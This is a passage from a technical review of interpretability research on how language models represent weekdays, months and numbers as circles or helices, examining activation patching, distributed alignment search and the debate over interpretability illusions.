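In the prompt "Two days from Monday is", the activation at "Monday" has 4,096 dimensions, and the circle of weekdays occupies only two of them. To test whether later layers use this circle to identify the weekday, researchers move the activation to another day's position in the plane and check whether the answer changes to match.

### Moving Monday to Thursday

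If Monday is day 1 on a circle with period 7, it is at 51.4°, the point (0.62, 0.78). Thursday is at 205.7°, the point (−0.90, −0.43). If the model uses the circle to identify the starting day, moving the point from Monday's position to Thursday's should change the answer from Wednesday to Saturday.

Researchers also have to decide what to do with the rest of the activation. Suppose a single number represents everything outside the plane, the full activation is (0.62, 0.78, 3), and the third number averages 1 over all the weekday questions. The edited activation is (−0.90, −0.43, 3) if they leave the third number unchanged and (−0.90, −0.43, 1) if they replace it with its average.

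In a real model, the plane is tilted relative to the 4,096 coordinates. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) deals with this by rotating the activations from both prompts so that each subspace gets its own block of coordinates. Its method then overwrites one block with the block from the other run and rotates the result back. The same edit can be written as

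x* = (I − Π)x + Πx′

where x is the original activation, x′ is the counterfactual one, I is the identity matrix and Π is the matrix that projects onto the plane. The first term keeps everything outside the plane, and the second supplies the new point. To patch two subspaces at once, Feucht and colleagues place the columns that span them side by side in one wider matrix.

Researchers can copy the new point from another run, as they do here, or compute it from the label "Thursday" with the cosine and sine formulas. Computing it also tests the proposed circular shape, because a computed point should work only if Thursday's activations lie near the position that the fitted circle gives them. A copied point can work however the days are arranged in the plane.

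### Backup pathways

The activation at "Monday" may encode the weekday in more than one way. Besides the circle, it probably holds some trace of the word itself, which later layers could use to compute the answer. Engels and colleagues call such alternative routes "backup" circuits, citing earlier work on GPT-2. If researchers replace only the circular part, a backup circuit would still use the trace of Monday and favour Wednesday.

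Suppose that the circle adds 4 to the logit of the answer it implies and the trace of the word adds 5. The possible edits to "Two days from Monday is" would then have these effects:

| Edit | Wednesday | Saturday | Difference | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9 | 0 | 9 | Wednesday |
| Circle moved to Thursday, rest kept | 5 | 4 | 1 | Wednesday |
| Circle moved to Thursday, rest averaged | 0 | 4 | −4 | Saturday |
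| Circle averaged, rest kept | 5 | 0 | 5 | Wednesday |
| Whole activation from a Thursday prompt | 0 | 9 | −9 | Saturday |

Moving the circle while keeping the rest of the activation doesn't change the answer in this example, although the model does use the circle. Only the logit difference shows the effect. When the rest is averaged, the answer changes to Saturday, even though the circle is normally the weaker of the two sources.

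A successful edit therefore shows different things depending on whether the rest of the activation is kept or averaged. If the answer changes while the rest still indicates Monday, the circle outweighs everything else in the vector. If the answer changes only when the rest is averaged, the circle is sufficient when nothing contradicts it, but the unedited model might rely mainly on something else. Testing whether the circle is necessary requires the opposite edit, which averages the plane and keeps the rest.

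Averaging can also remove something the calculation needs. It produces a vector the model would never produce by itself, so Grant and colleagues' concern about unnatural activations applies here. It also can't remove copies that attention has already moved to another token, which is one reason to make these edits in early layers.

### The circular intervention of Engels and colleagues

Engels and colleagues edited the weekday or month token in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They used the circular probe described earlier, in which a 5 × 4,096 matrix W extracts the top five principal components and a 2 × 5 matrix P turns these into a cosine and a sine. They computed the new point c′ from the label of the target day and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. Their printed formula is

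x* = x̄ + WᵀP⁺(c′ − x̄)

where x̄ is the average activation over all the prompts and P⁺ is the pseudoinverse of P, which converts a point on the circle back into five components. The subtraction is impossible as printed, because c′ has two coordinates and x̄ has 4,096. The average has to pass through the probe first:

x* = x̄ + WᵀP⁺(c′ − PWx̄)

The bracket is now the step from the average point to the target within the plane. P⁺ and Wᵀ turn this step into a change in the full activation, which the formula adds to x̄. For example, if the real circle has a radius of 3, the probe divides by 3 to get a circle of radius 1, and P⁺ multiplies by 3 to restore the original radius. Applying the probe to x* gives exactly c′, because WWᵀ and PP⁺ are identity matrices. Every weekday occurs equally often, so if the probe fits well, the average lies near the centre of the circle and the term PWx̄ makes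 little difference.

The formula does not use the original activation x. If the target is Thursday, "Two days from Monday" and "Two days from Friday" get the same new vector, so that token no longer carries any information about Monday or Friday. The vectors for the seven possible targets differ only in their position in the plane.

The researchers tried every other day as a target for each of the 49 weekday prompts, which made 294 edits, and did the same for the 144 month prompts, which made 1,584. They included questions that the models answer wrongly. The score was the average logit of the original answer minus that of the target answer, so a more negative number means a stronger effect. They compared the circular edit with three baselines:

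- They copied the top five principal components from a run with the target day and left the rest unchanged.
- They copied the whole activation from that run.
- They replaced the whole activation with the average.

The last baseline erases the day without replacing it. For each offset, the tests include every pair of days in both directions, and swapping the two days reverses the sign of the logit difference. If only the edited activation contained information about the original day, these differences must cancel and the baseline must be exactly zero. Any other value means that information about the original day had already reached other tokens.

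In early layers, the circular edit had almost the same effect as copying the whole activation, in both models and on both tasks. The effect dropped around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the input concept to the last token. Engels and colleagues concluded that the circle is causally involved in computing the answer, especially for weekdays.

The circular edit was also usually stronger than copying the top five components. The circle can't contain more information than those components, because its plane lies inside the space they span. The circular edit computes the new point and averages the rest of the activation, while the five-component edit copies the new point and leaves the rest alone. The most likely explanation for the stronger effect is that the rest of the activation contains another trace of the original day, as in the example with the backup.

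In that example, however, the averaged edit was much weaker than the whole-activation patch (−4 compared with −9). Engels and colleagues found almost no such gap in early layers. Both results make sense if the copies are redundant, so that either alone can produce nearly the full effect, but they are also compatible with a model that normally uses both.

The published error bars for the weekday edits are probably too narrow because they treat all 294 results as independent. The seven offsets and seven targets give only 49 different edited runs, unless traces of the original day remain elsewhere.

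### The same edit in a plane from ordinary text

The three baselines do not include a probe fitted to the weekdays in a shuffled order. This omission matters because a probe with five components fits even a shuffled week with an average R² of 0.83. Engels and colleagues partly addressed this in a second experiment, where they fitted a probe in the two-dimensional plane they had found by clustering autoencoder features. In that plane, a shuffled week would reach an average R² of only 0.33. They had also derived the plane from general text instead of the 49 questions.

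They fitted both probes at layer 8 of Mistral 7B and also used them, without refitting, at neighbouring layers:

| Probe fitted at layer 8 | Edit at layer 8 | Edit at layer 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five principal components | −2.58 | 0.029 |
| Autoencoder plane | −2.01 | −2.32 |

The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so at layer 8 the target answer was typically about 13 times as probable as the original answer with the ordinary probe, and about 7 times as probable with the autoencoder plane. These scores don't show how often the target was the model's top answer, because a third day could have ranked higher.

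At layer 6, the ordinary probe scored almost exactly zero, the score we would expect from erasing the weekday. This would happen if the averaging removed Monday but the edit wrote Thursday into directions that layer 6 does not use for weekdays. The autoencoder plane worked at both layers. Engels and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder may have found a "more 'true'" feature, or at least a more robust one. A simpler explanation is that the ordinary probe had more freedom to fit peculiarities of the weekday questions at layer 8.

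### A helix for numbers

Plain numbers need several circles, and researchers can test them all in one edit. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the activation at the token for a number a as

h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)]

with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix C has nine columns, one for each function in the brackets. They call this shape, with four circles and one line, a generalised helix.

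This model predicts the activation from the number, the reverse of what a probe does. The researchers reduced the activations to 100 principal components, fitted the coefficients by linear regression and converted the result back to the original number of dimensions. Only eight of the nine functions contribute to the fit, because the sine with period 2 is zero for every whole number.

They chose periods 2, 5 and 10 because of peaks in the Fourier spectrum of GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. They were more cautious about period 100, which they included because its component was large and because people write numbers in base 10. The inputs ran only from 0 to 99, which is one turn of the longest circle, so the fit can't show whether the circle closes at 100 or the numbers only follow a curve up to that point. GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently, with a sharp break at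 100 in the first principal component.

To test the helix, the researchers ran the model on an original prompt a′+b and replaced the activation at a′ with the fitted h(a). This discards anything the helix doesn't describe, so here too the edit removes most backups within the vector. They measured how much the logit of a + b rose, averaged over 100 pairs of prompts that the model answered correctly. A higher score means a stronger effect, unlike in the weekday experiment.

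They compared the helix with the whole activation from the run on a+b, its first nine principal components, the four circles without the line, and a polynomial with powers of a up to the ninth. The table gives results for the best layer in GPT-J. The first column of numbers is the rise in the logit with the whole activation, and the others are percentages of that rise:

| Task | Whole activation | Helix | Circles only | Nine components | Polynomial |
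| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a + b | 8.34 | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

For addition and subtraction, the helix comes closest to the effect of the whole activation. Beating the nine components is a demanding test, because they contain real measurements along the directions in which the activations vary most. Most of the effect on addition comes from the circles, since removing the line lowers it only from 86% to 82%. (On a mod 2, even the whole activation has little effect, and most of the fits slightly exceed it.)

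Several controls support the result for addition. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers still outperformed the principal components on the other 20%. When the numbers were shuffled before fitting, the edit had no meaningful effect, so the formula can't fit numbers in just any order. Fitting the second number, b, gave similar results. Removing only the helix directions from GPT-J's activations damaged addition about as much as removing the whole activation. The helix is therefore nearly sufficient and nearly necessary for carrying the inputs to addition in GPT-J.

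Kantamneni and Tegmark repeated the patching test on Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The helix and the circles again beat the other fits for most parameter counts. With instructions suited to each model, GPT-J answered 80.5% of the additions correctly, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

### Where the circles are not enough

The helix does worse than the nine principal components on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0. On integer division, it does no better than the polynomial, so the periodic part shows no sign of helping. The result for x − a = 0 is more surprising, because the model only has to repeat a, yet the helix achieves just 68% of the full effect. The helix must leave out something about the number that the model uses even for copying. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that numbers may have further structure and limit their stronger claim to addition.

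*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports a different kind of failure. Its researchers tried to transfer the benefits of fine-tuning by copying parts of a fine-tuned model's activations into the base model. Copying the coordinates in the Fourier plane raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%, about the same as copying those in a random subspace (37.2%). They then found the directions along which the two models' activations differed most. Copying the coordinates along these directions at layer 18 raised accuracy to 73.0%, and 16 directions were enough to recover 91% to 94% of the fine-tuned model's performance.

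The experiment shows that the improvement from fine-tuning was mostly outside the Fourier plane, so an edit limited to the circles would have missed most of it. The base model may still use its circles. If both models represent a number at the same point on a circle, copying that point between them changes nothing, however much they rely on it.

### One circle for each digit

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, fitted a separate circle to each decimal digit. These circles match the ones in the helix only for the units digit, where both have period 10. On the tens-digit circle, for example, 14 and 19 are both at 36° and 20 is at 72°, whereas on a circle of period 100 the same numbers are at 50.4°, 68.4° and 72°.

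The idea came from Llama 3 8B's mistakes. When the researchers asked it to add seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. A model that stored each sum as a position on a line, with some noise, should instead miss by small amounts. Llama was also about as accurate at comparing numbers that differ only in the units digit (94%) as numbers that differ only in the hundreds digit (92%).

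They trained the probes on 1,800 numbers below about 2,000 and tested them on 200 others. A number counted as correct only if the probes recovered every digit. Averaged over layers from 3 onwards, the base-10 probes were right for 91% of numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Base 5 reached 67% and 72%, and the other small bases stayed below 20%. Using a single circle for the whole number almost never recovered the exact value. Although trained only on numerals, the Llama probes also worked to some extent on number words, with a peak accuracy of 68.6% on "zero" to "fifty".

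To test whether Llama 3 8B uses these circles, the researchers gave it prompts like "375 + 0 =" and edited the number's activation at layer 3. Reversing the sign of both coordinates moves a point half a turn round its circle, which adds 5 to the digit, dropping any carry. Turning the tens circle should therefore change 375 to 325. They tried this for every number from 0 to 999 and each of its three digits:

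| Edited digit | Exactly the intended number | Close to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hundreds | 15% | 47% |
| Tens | 10% | 50% |
| Units | 15% | 50% |

An exact result requires the edited digit to change by 5 and the other two to stay the same. Choosing one of the thousand numbers at random would achieve this 0.1% of the time, and editing along a straight line representing the number's value did so less than 1% of the time. The digit circles clearly affect the output, but editing them still fails to give an exact result in at least 85% of cases. Levy and Geva describe a result as "close" when the digit changed but was one away from the target. These results are less impressive than they look, because a randomly chosen digit would be within one step of the target 30% of the time, even if the other digits never changed.

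The edit also needed a large scaling factor, so Levy and Geva multiplied the reversed component by 19, the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number. They reasoned that if the activation contained several representations of the number, enlarging the edited one would make the model give it more weight. Engels and colleagues used averaging to suppress the other representations, whereas this edit tries to outweigh them. The scaling also puts the point far outside the circle, where later layers may respond unpredictably, so some edits could fail because of the method even if the model uses the circle. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may have secondary representations, or that some information may leave the token before layer 3.

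Storing digits separately plausibly makes a model less sensitive to small errors. Levy and Geva point out that an error of 1% turns 120 into 121 if the number is a position on a line, whereas an error of 1% in a digit's position is too small to change the digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark similarly found that a linear representation in GPT-J was too imprecise for exact addition. They fitted a straight line to the number activations with an R² of 0.997 and added numbers by adding their positions on it. For sums below 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time.

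### Editing the input and editing the answer

Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, compared edits to the input with edits to the answer, layer by layer. They used questions about months, weekdays and clock hours in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Qwen 2.5 7B. (Llama answered 95% of the month questions correctly. This is well above the 81% that Feucht and colleagues measured with their own question and offsets up to twelve, so the wording or the scoring must matter.)

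The input edit added the difference between two months' average activations, taken at the month's token. In "Two months from January is", adding February's average minus January's should change the answer from March to April. The output edit was made at the last token, where activations were averaged over prompts to which the model gave the same answer. To change March to April, it added April's average minus March's. Each edit was scored by the change in the new answer's logit minus the change in the old answer's.

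Input edits had the larger effect in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and output edits in the last third. Changing the offset's token instead of the month's gave the same pattern. The switch came at a similar depth in all three tasks.

As with whole-activation patching, part of this pattern is inevitable, because an edit at the last token has no effect before the first layer and acts directly on the answer after the final one. The informative part is the depth at which the effect shifts from one edit to the other. A test of whether the model uses a circle therefore has to target the input in early layers and the answer in late layers.

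These edits don't isolate a circle, because the difference between the January and February averages contains everything that distinguishes the two months on average, including any backups in the same vector. This may be why the input edits worked without averaging the rest.

Haim and McNamee also tried "angular" edits, where the angle means the direction of the whole 4,096-dimensional activation (3,584 dimensions in Qwen), not a position on a circle of months. They gave the activation the average direction for the target month or answer and kept its original length. Angular output edits still worked in late layers, but angular input edits were largely ineffective at every depth. Changing only the length did almost nothing.

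The final step of the model may explain what happens in the late layers. Changing the direction of the last vector can reverse the order of the answers, but doubling its length only makes the model more confident. For example, two logits of 4 and 2 might become 8 and 4, which leaves the order unchanged.

This doesn't explain why the angular input edits failed in early layers. If the activations for different months have similar lengths, giving January's activation the average direction for February is nearly the same as replacing it with February's average activation. Engels and colleagues found that replacing the whole activation works in early layers, as does replacing the circle and averaging the rest. Haim and McNamee used later versions of Llama and Mistral, but their additive input edits did work in these models, so the change of version isn't an obvious explanation. Because the failure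 of the angular edits is so hard to explain, it doesn't count as evidence against circular inputs.

### From the operand to the answer

The successful edits of weekday and number circles all change an operand, an input to the calculation, before the model uses it. They show that the plane carries the operand in a form that later layers can use, but they don't show whether those layers rotate it, add to it or look up the answer.

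The weekday circle in the experiments by Engels and colleagues is therefore compatible with the base-10 addition that Feucht and colleagues describe in Llama-3.1-8B. In that account, later layers could read a month from its circle and turn it into an ordinary number. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue instead that models add numbers with the clock algorithm. Replacing the helix at the token for *a* can't distinguish between these accounts, because doing so requires changing the result of the calculation at the last token.

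## Learning the subspace by optimisation, and how that can mislead

To edit the result of a calculation, researchers must know which directions of the last token's activation contain it. Circular probes may miss these directions, as they did at layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B. Distributed alignment search (DAS) avoids this problem by not assuming that the representation has a particular shape. It uses gradient descent to search for any subspace that, when patched, produces the outputs a causal model predicts.

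### How the search works

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) developed DAS in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* because earlier experiments had to test possible locations one at a time and relied on the assumption that each variable had its own set of neurons. This assumption fails in a tiny network from their paper, which takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. The network rotates the pair by 20° to get two hidden values, adds them and answers "true" if the total is above 1.8.

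The network always answers correctly. The inputs (0, 1) give hidden values of −0.34 and 0.94, and (1, 1) gives 0.60 and 1.28. To change the first input from 0 to 1, we might copy the first hidden value from the (1, 1) run into the (0, 1) run. The answer should become "true", but the total is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is too low. The swap fails because each hidden value mixes both inputs. If we undo the rotation before swapping, each input has its own coordinate and every swap gives the right answer.

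Nobody knows the right rotation for a language model in advance, so DAS learns it. For a subspace of k dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B, it learns a 4,096 × k matrix R whose columns have length one and are perpendicular to each other. The patched activation is

h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o)

where h_o comes from the original prompt and h_c from the counterfactual one. Rᵀ reads off an activation's k coordinates in the subspace, the bracket is the change in those coordinates, and R converts the change back into 4,096 numbers. This is the same edit as the one for the plane of a circle, with RRᵀ as the projection matrix.

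Take the earlier example of patching the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April", for which the causal model predicts December. Researchers patch with the current R and compute the cross-entropy loss, which here is

loss = −log(probability of "December" in the patched run)

Gradient descent then adjusts R to make December more likely, and this repeats over thousands of pairs. The language model's weights stay fixed.

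The search requires a hypothesised causal model, which supplies the target outputs. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where" because researchers first specify the variable and then look for its location in the network. They score the result by its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). A perfect IIA for every variable would mean that all possible interventions have the same effect in the network and in the causal model, but in practice researchers can test only a sample of them.

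Researchers also have to choose k. A subspace that is too small can't hold the variable, and one that is too large also carries other information. At k = 4,096 the patch replaces the whole activation. Researchers usually train with several values of k and compare the scores. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) proposes a variant, Boundless DAS, that also learns the dimension. Boundless DAS gives each rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1, which sets how much of the counterfactual value to mix in.

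### Layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B

Feucht and colleagues trained DAS separately for each task to find the input concept, the offset and the output concept at the last token, after every attention block and every MLP. For each task, they used 3,584 pairs for training and held back 512 for testing, all built from prompts that the model answers correctly. They tried up to eight dimensions for months and weekdays, and up to 16 for hours and addition, because eight were not enough to reach 90%.

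The test scores at layer 18, with the best dimension for each variable, were:

| Task | Input concept, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Output concept, after the MLP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

In the three cyclic tasks, patching just before the MLP can change either input without changing the other. Just after the MLP, the IIA for the input month falls by about 80 percentage points. Feucht and colleagues say that the inputs have been "consumed" and conclude that this MLP does a major part of the calculation. The inputs may still be present in the activation, because an MLP only adds to the residual stream, but later layers apparently no longer depend on them.

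The scores vary more than the paper's text suggests. It says that patches isolate both inputs of the cyclic tasks with more than 95% accuracy, but the scores for the input month and the input hour fall slightly short of that. Those gaps are within the sampling error of about two percentage points for 512 pairs. Feucht and colleagues also say that the output concept reaches 100% after layer 18, but about one in seven month patches still fails immediately after that layer's MLP, which is too large a gap for sampling error to explain. A subspace with more than eight dimensions might have done better.

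For addition, more than a third of the patches on either input fail. The success rate is still far above the 1% or so that a patch with no effect would score, but the failures mean that DAS does not separate the two numbers cleanly. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the numbers are more "fused" than in the cyclic tasks. This is plausible, since a + b and b + a have the same answer, so tracking which number came first would help the model little. The evidence that all four tasks work alike at layer 18 is therefore stronger for the result than for the inputs.

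Held-out pairs are a weaker test than held-out prompts would be, because they can combine prompts already seen in training. Llama answers 70 of the 98 weekday prompts correctly, and each of those 70 appears about 100 times in the training pairs. For months, 188 prompts appear about 38 times each. With eight dimensions, R has 32,768 entries, so it could easily fit peculiarities of so few prompts.

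Feucht and colleagues also picked the best k by its score on the test pairs, which probably raises the score by no more than a point or two. They chose the training settings from 18 combinations, using the input weekday just before the layer 18 MLP, which they already knew was important. Other layers may therefore be at a slight disadvantage, but this can't explain why the other tasks and variables show a similar pattern.

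Feucht and colleagues also found that the subspaces for different tasks overlap. They measured this with principal angles, which compare the closest directions in two subspaces, then the next closest, and so on. The average cosine of these angles is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. For the output concept, the average cosine rises around layers 16 to 20, to well above the average for 1,000 pairs of random 16-dimensional subspaces. This baseline is easy to beat because random subspaces of that size are almost perpendicular in 4,096 dimensions, with an average cosine of about 0.05. Training started each R inside the directions that account for at least 90% of the variance in the activations, so random subspaces drawn from those directions would be a fairer comparison.

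These scores suggest where the model combines the inputs, but other experiments have to show how. None of the scores shows that the model represents the variables as circles, because eight dimensions can hold seven weekdays in any arrangement. They also favour neither rotation nor ordinary addition. Testing transfer between tasks and ablating individual neurons also provide checks that don't rely on the IIA of DAS alone.

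### Waking a silent pathway

The training loss depends only on the output, so DAS may find a direction that produces the right answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls this an interpretability illusion.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is −1 for one value of a concept and 1 for the other, but no later layer uses it. The second drives the output, but it is 0 for both values. The original activation is (−1, 0) and the counterfactual is (1, 0). Patching along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 replaces the original's dot product with that direction, −1/√2, with the counterfactual's, 1/√2. The difference is √2, so the patch adds √2 times the direction, which is (1, 1), to (−1, 0) and gives (0, 1).

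| Direction patched | Patched activation | Does the output change? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | No |
| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | No |
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | No |
| Diagonal | (0, 1) | Yes |

The diagonal patch takes the difference between the prompts from the coordinate that nothing reads and adds part of it to the coordinate that controls the output. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction causally disconnected and the second dormant. The patch makes it look as if the model passes the concept on through this activation, although replacing the entire activation has no effect. (The point (0, 1) is also unlike anything the model produces by itself, which is the problem that Grant and colleagues raise.)

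Disconnected directions are common among the neurons of an MLP, because its output matrix maps the neuron values to a shorter vector. In GPT-2 small, the matrix maps 3,072 values to 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect on the output. In Llama-3.1-8B, it maps 14,336 values to 4,096, so at least 71% have no effect.

Makelov and colleagues found such a case in GPT-2 small, using the same kind of sentences about John and Mary as Zhang and Nanda. The variable is whether the name that occurs only once is the first or second name in the sentence. Earlier work had traced this information through attention heads in layers 7 to 10 and had found no significant contribution from the layer 8 MLP. Makelov and colleagues trained DAS to find one direction in the activations of that MLP's neurons and another in the residual stream after layer 8.

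They then split each direction into a part that later components read and a part that those components ignore. For the MLP, the output matrix determines the ignored part. The residual stream has no direction that every later component ignores, so they counted as "read" the 192 dimensions that control where three attention heads attend. These heads are known to copy the right name. The score is the percentage by which a patch reduces the right name's lead in logits over the wrong one. A score above 100% means that the wrong name is ahead on average.

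| Patch | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Part that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Part that they ignore | 0% | 13.9% |

Removing the ignored part eliminates most of the effect of the direction in the MLP, but the direction in the residual stream keeps nearly all of its effect. Replacing all the MLP neurons slightly increases the right name's lead. The residual stream direction is also close to the direction that most strongly shifts the three heads' attention between the names, with a cosine of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors.

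Using more dimensions did not solve the problem. With 100 dimensions, the illusion was slightly stronger than with one. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a larger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. Overfitting can't easily explain the original result, because they tested the directions on new names, objects, places and sentence templates. (DAS did overfit when they trained it with only a few names.)

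They argue that the residual stream is less vulnerable because that one vector contains everything earlier layers have written at a token, whereas information can go around an MLP. Feucht and colleagues' subspaces are all in the residual stream at the last token, so this objection is less serious for them than it would be for subspaces of MLP neurons.

### Whether these directions are illusions

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". They point out that patches along the MLP direction changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the direction in the residual stream, and they would count 4% as a failure to find the variable. In their own runs, the rates were about 4% and 70%, and they also found the variable in the output of layer 8's attention block, at 48%,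 so someone judging DAS by its IIA would have looked in the right place.

Makelov and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that several components often share a task, so one that shifts half the logit difference matters even if it rarely changes the answer. Wu and colleagues object that such percentages can look large when almost nothing has changed. For example, a fall in the right answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as roughly a 50% effect. That is true when the model is nearly undecided, but here its average logit difference was about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 for the right name. Reducing this difference by 46.7% lowers the odds to roughly 6 to 1, which is a substantial effect for one direction in one MLP.

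Makelov and colleagues also reported the illusion for facts, such as making GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues' criticism is stronger here, because each direction was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to produce "Rome", so it fits a trivial causal model that always returns the counterfactual answer. The experiment with names doesn't have this weakness.

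The replies also disagree about whether removing the ignored part is a fair test. Makelov and colleagues had illustrated the illusion with a network that turns an input x into (x, 0, x) and then computes

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The third coordinate carries x, and the output equals x. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 also changes the output from x to the counterfactual input, but through the second coordinate, which is normally inactive. Wu and colleagues applied the test to the third coordinate by patching along (0, 0.4, 0.2), the part of (0, 0, 1) that affects the output. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 gave an output of 1.8 instead of 5, only 20% of the full change, so the test rejected a direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful.

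This result depends on the length of the vector. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length one, whereas the part that remains has a length of only 0.45. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling it would make the loss even larger, but the calculation gives an output of 5, the full effect. The illusory direction also gives 5 after the same rescaling. With only one output, every direction has the same read part once it is rescaled, so the test can't separate good directions from bad ones in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial there, because rotating the hidden coordinates exchanges the two roles. In GPT-2, they could rely on what was already known about the components that write and read the order of the names.

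Wu and colleagues' more general point still holds after this correction. Activations naturally vary with the input along directions that the next component ignores, and a direction fitted to those activations will usually include some of that variation. An ignored part is therefore no reason to reject a direction. The direction in the residual stream also had one, and still worked without it. The MLP direction is suspicious because most of its effect disappears without the ignored part, and because replacing the whole MLP activation has no similar effect.

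### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

DAS uses rotations, but the same procedure works with any reversible function. Grant and colleagues write the general form as z = A(h), where A turns an activation into a vector with one block for each variable and another for everything else. Researchers swap a block between runs and apply the inverse of A. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, researchers could match any neural network to any algorithm if A could be any reversible function.

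A calendar question shows how this could happen. Suppose the activation at the last token contains the starting month and the offset, and the model hasn't added them yet. Let A replace the starting month with the angle of the answer and keep the offset. For "six months after August", the answer is February and the angle is 60°. Researchers patch this angle into "two months after April". The inverse of A then converts the patched angle back to the starting month that gives February with an offset of two, which is December. The model continues as if the question were "two months after December" and answers February.

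The rotation model predicts February, so it would get a perfect score even if Llama went on to add 12 and 2 in base 10, because the function A would have done the rotation instead of Llama. A similar function that computes a sum would give the add-then-reduce model a perfect score at the same layer.

Sutter and colleagues do not show that a linear subspace can match any algorithm. Turning one position on a circle by an angle that depends on another input requires multiplying coordinates, as in the angle-addition formulas, and a rotation matrix with fixed entries can't do that. The scores above also show that linear DAS can't fit everything, since it does poorly on the inputs to addition, on the input month after the layer 18 MLP and on the neurons of GPT-2's layer 8 MLP.

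The linear restriction is still an assumption about how models store information, so a model may store a variable with low IIA in a form that no linear subspace isolates. Researchers who drop the restriction face Sutter and colleagues' dilemma, because they have no principled way to decide how much complexity in A to accept for a better score.

A linear subspace can also appear to contain a result before the model has computed it. Suppose the starting month and the offset are positions along two perpendicular lines, so that "two months after April" is at (4, 2) and "three months after November" is at (11, 3). Patching the diagonal component from the second prompt into the first moves (4, 2) to (8, 6), which has the same sum as (11, 3). The model would then answer February, as a causal model with a sum predicts, even though it had not yet added the two numbers at the point of the patch. The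 fall in the input scores after Llama's layer 18 MLP is evidence against this explanation, because if the output subspace only combined two unprocessed inputs, researchers should still be able to change one of them separately.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defends the wider approach. It treats a computational explanation as a kind of causal explanation, in which the computational model identifies the relevant causal structure. A good explanation should let us work out what would happen if things were different and, at least in principle, give us some control. By that standard, a successful patch is evidence of the right kind. In the December example, however, the causal model is correct about the network and A together, and we learn little from it about the network alone. This position therefore explains why interventions matter,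 but does not by itself determine which functions A to allow.

Sparse autoencoders also choose linear directions, but without any information about the variable. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, challenges their usefulness for isolating variables that researchers have already specified. DAS has an advantage here because the causal model's predictions guide its search. The same guidance allows it to exploit a silent pathway, so outperforming an autoencoder does not prove that a DAS subspace is faithful.

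### Controls

Running DAS on an untrained network tests how much the search can achieve by itself. Geiger and colleagues did this with randomly initialised networks that were right half the time, no better than chance. The IIA did not improve when the hidden layer was small, but it rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. They took this as confirmation that DAS can't build entirely new behaviour from random structure. The result also shows that DAS can raise the IIA without learned structure if the space is large enough. Llama's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and the weekday pairs come from only 70 prompts. Running the same search on an untrained Llama would show how much of the 98% is due to the search.

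Testing rival variables checks the causal model more directly. In their main experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained a network to decide whether two pairs of objects have the same relation (equal or unequal), so that (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are both "true". A causal model with both equality relations reached an IIA of 100%. A model that stored only the identity of the first object stayed at about 50%, although it also solves the task perfectly. These scores are for training data, but a search that could fit any causal model should have raised both.

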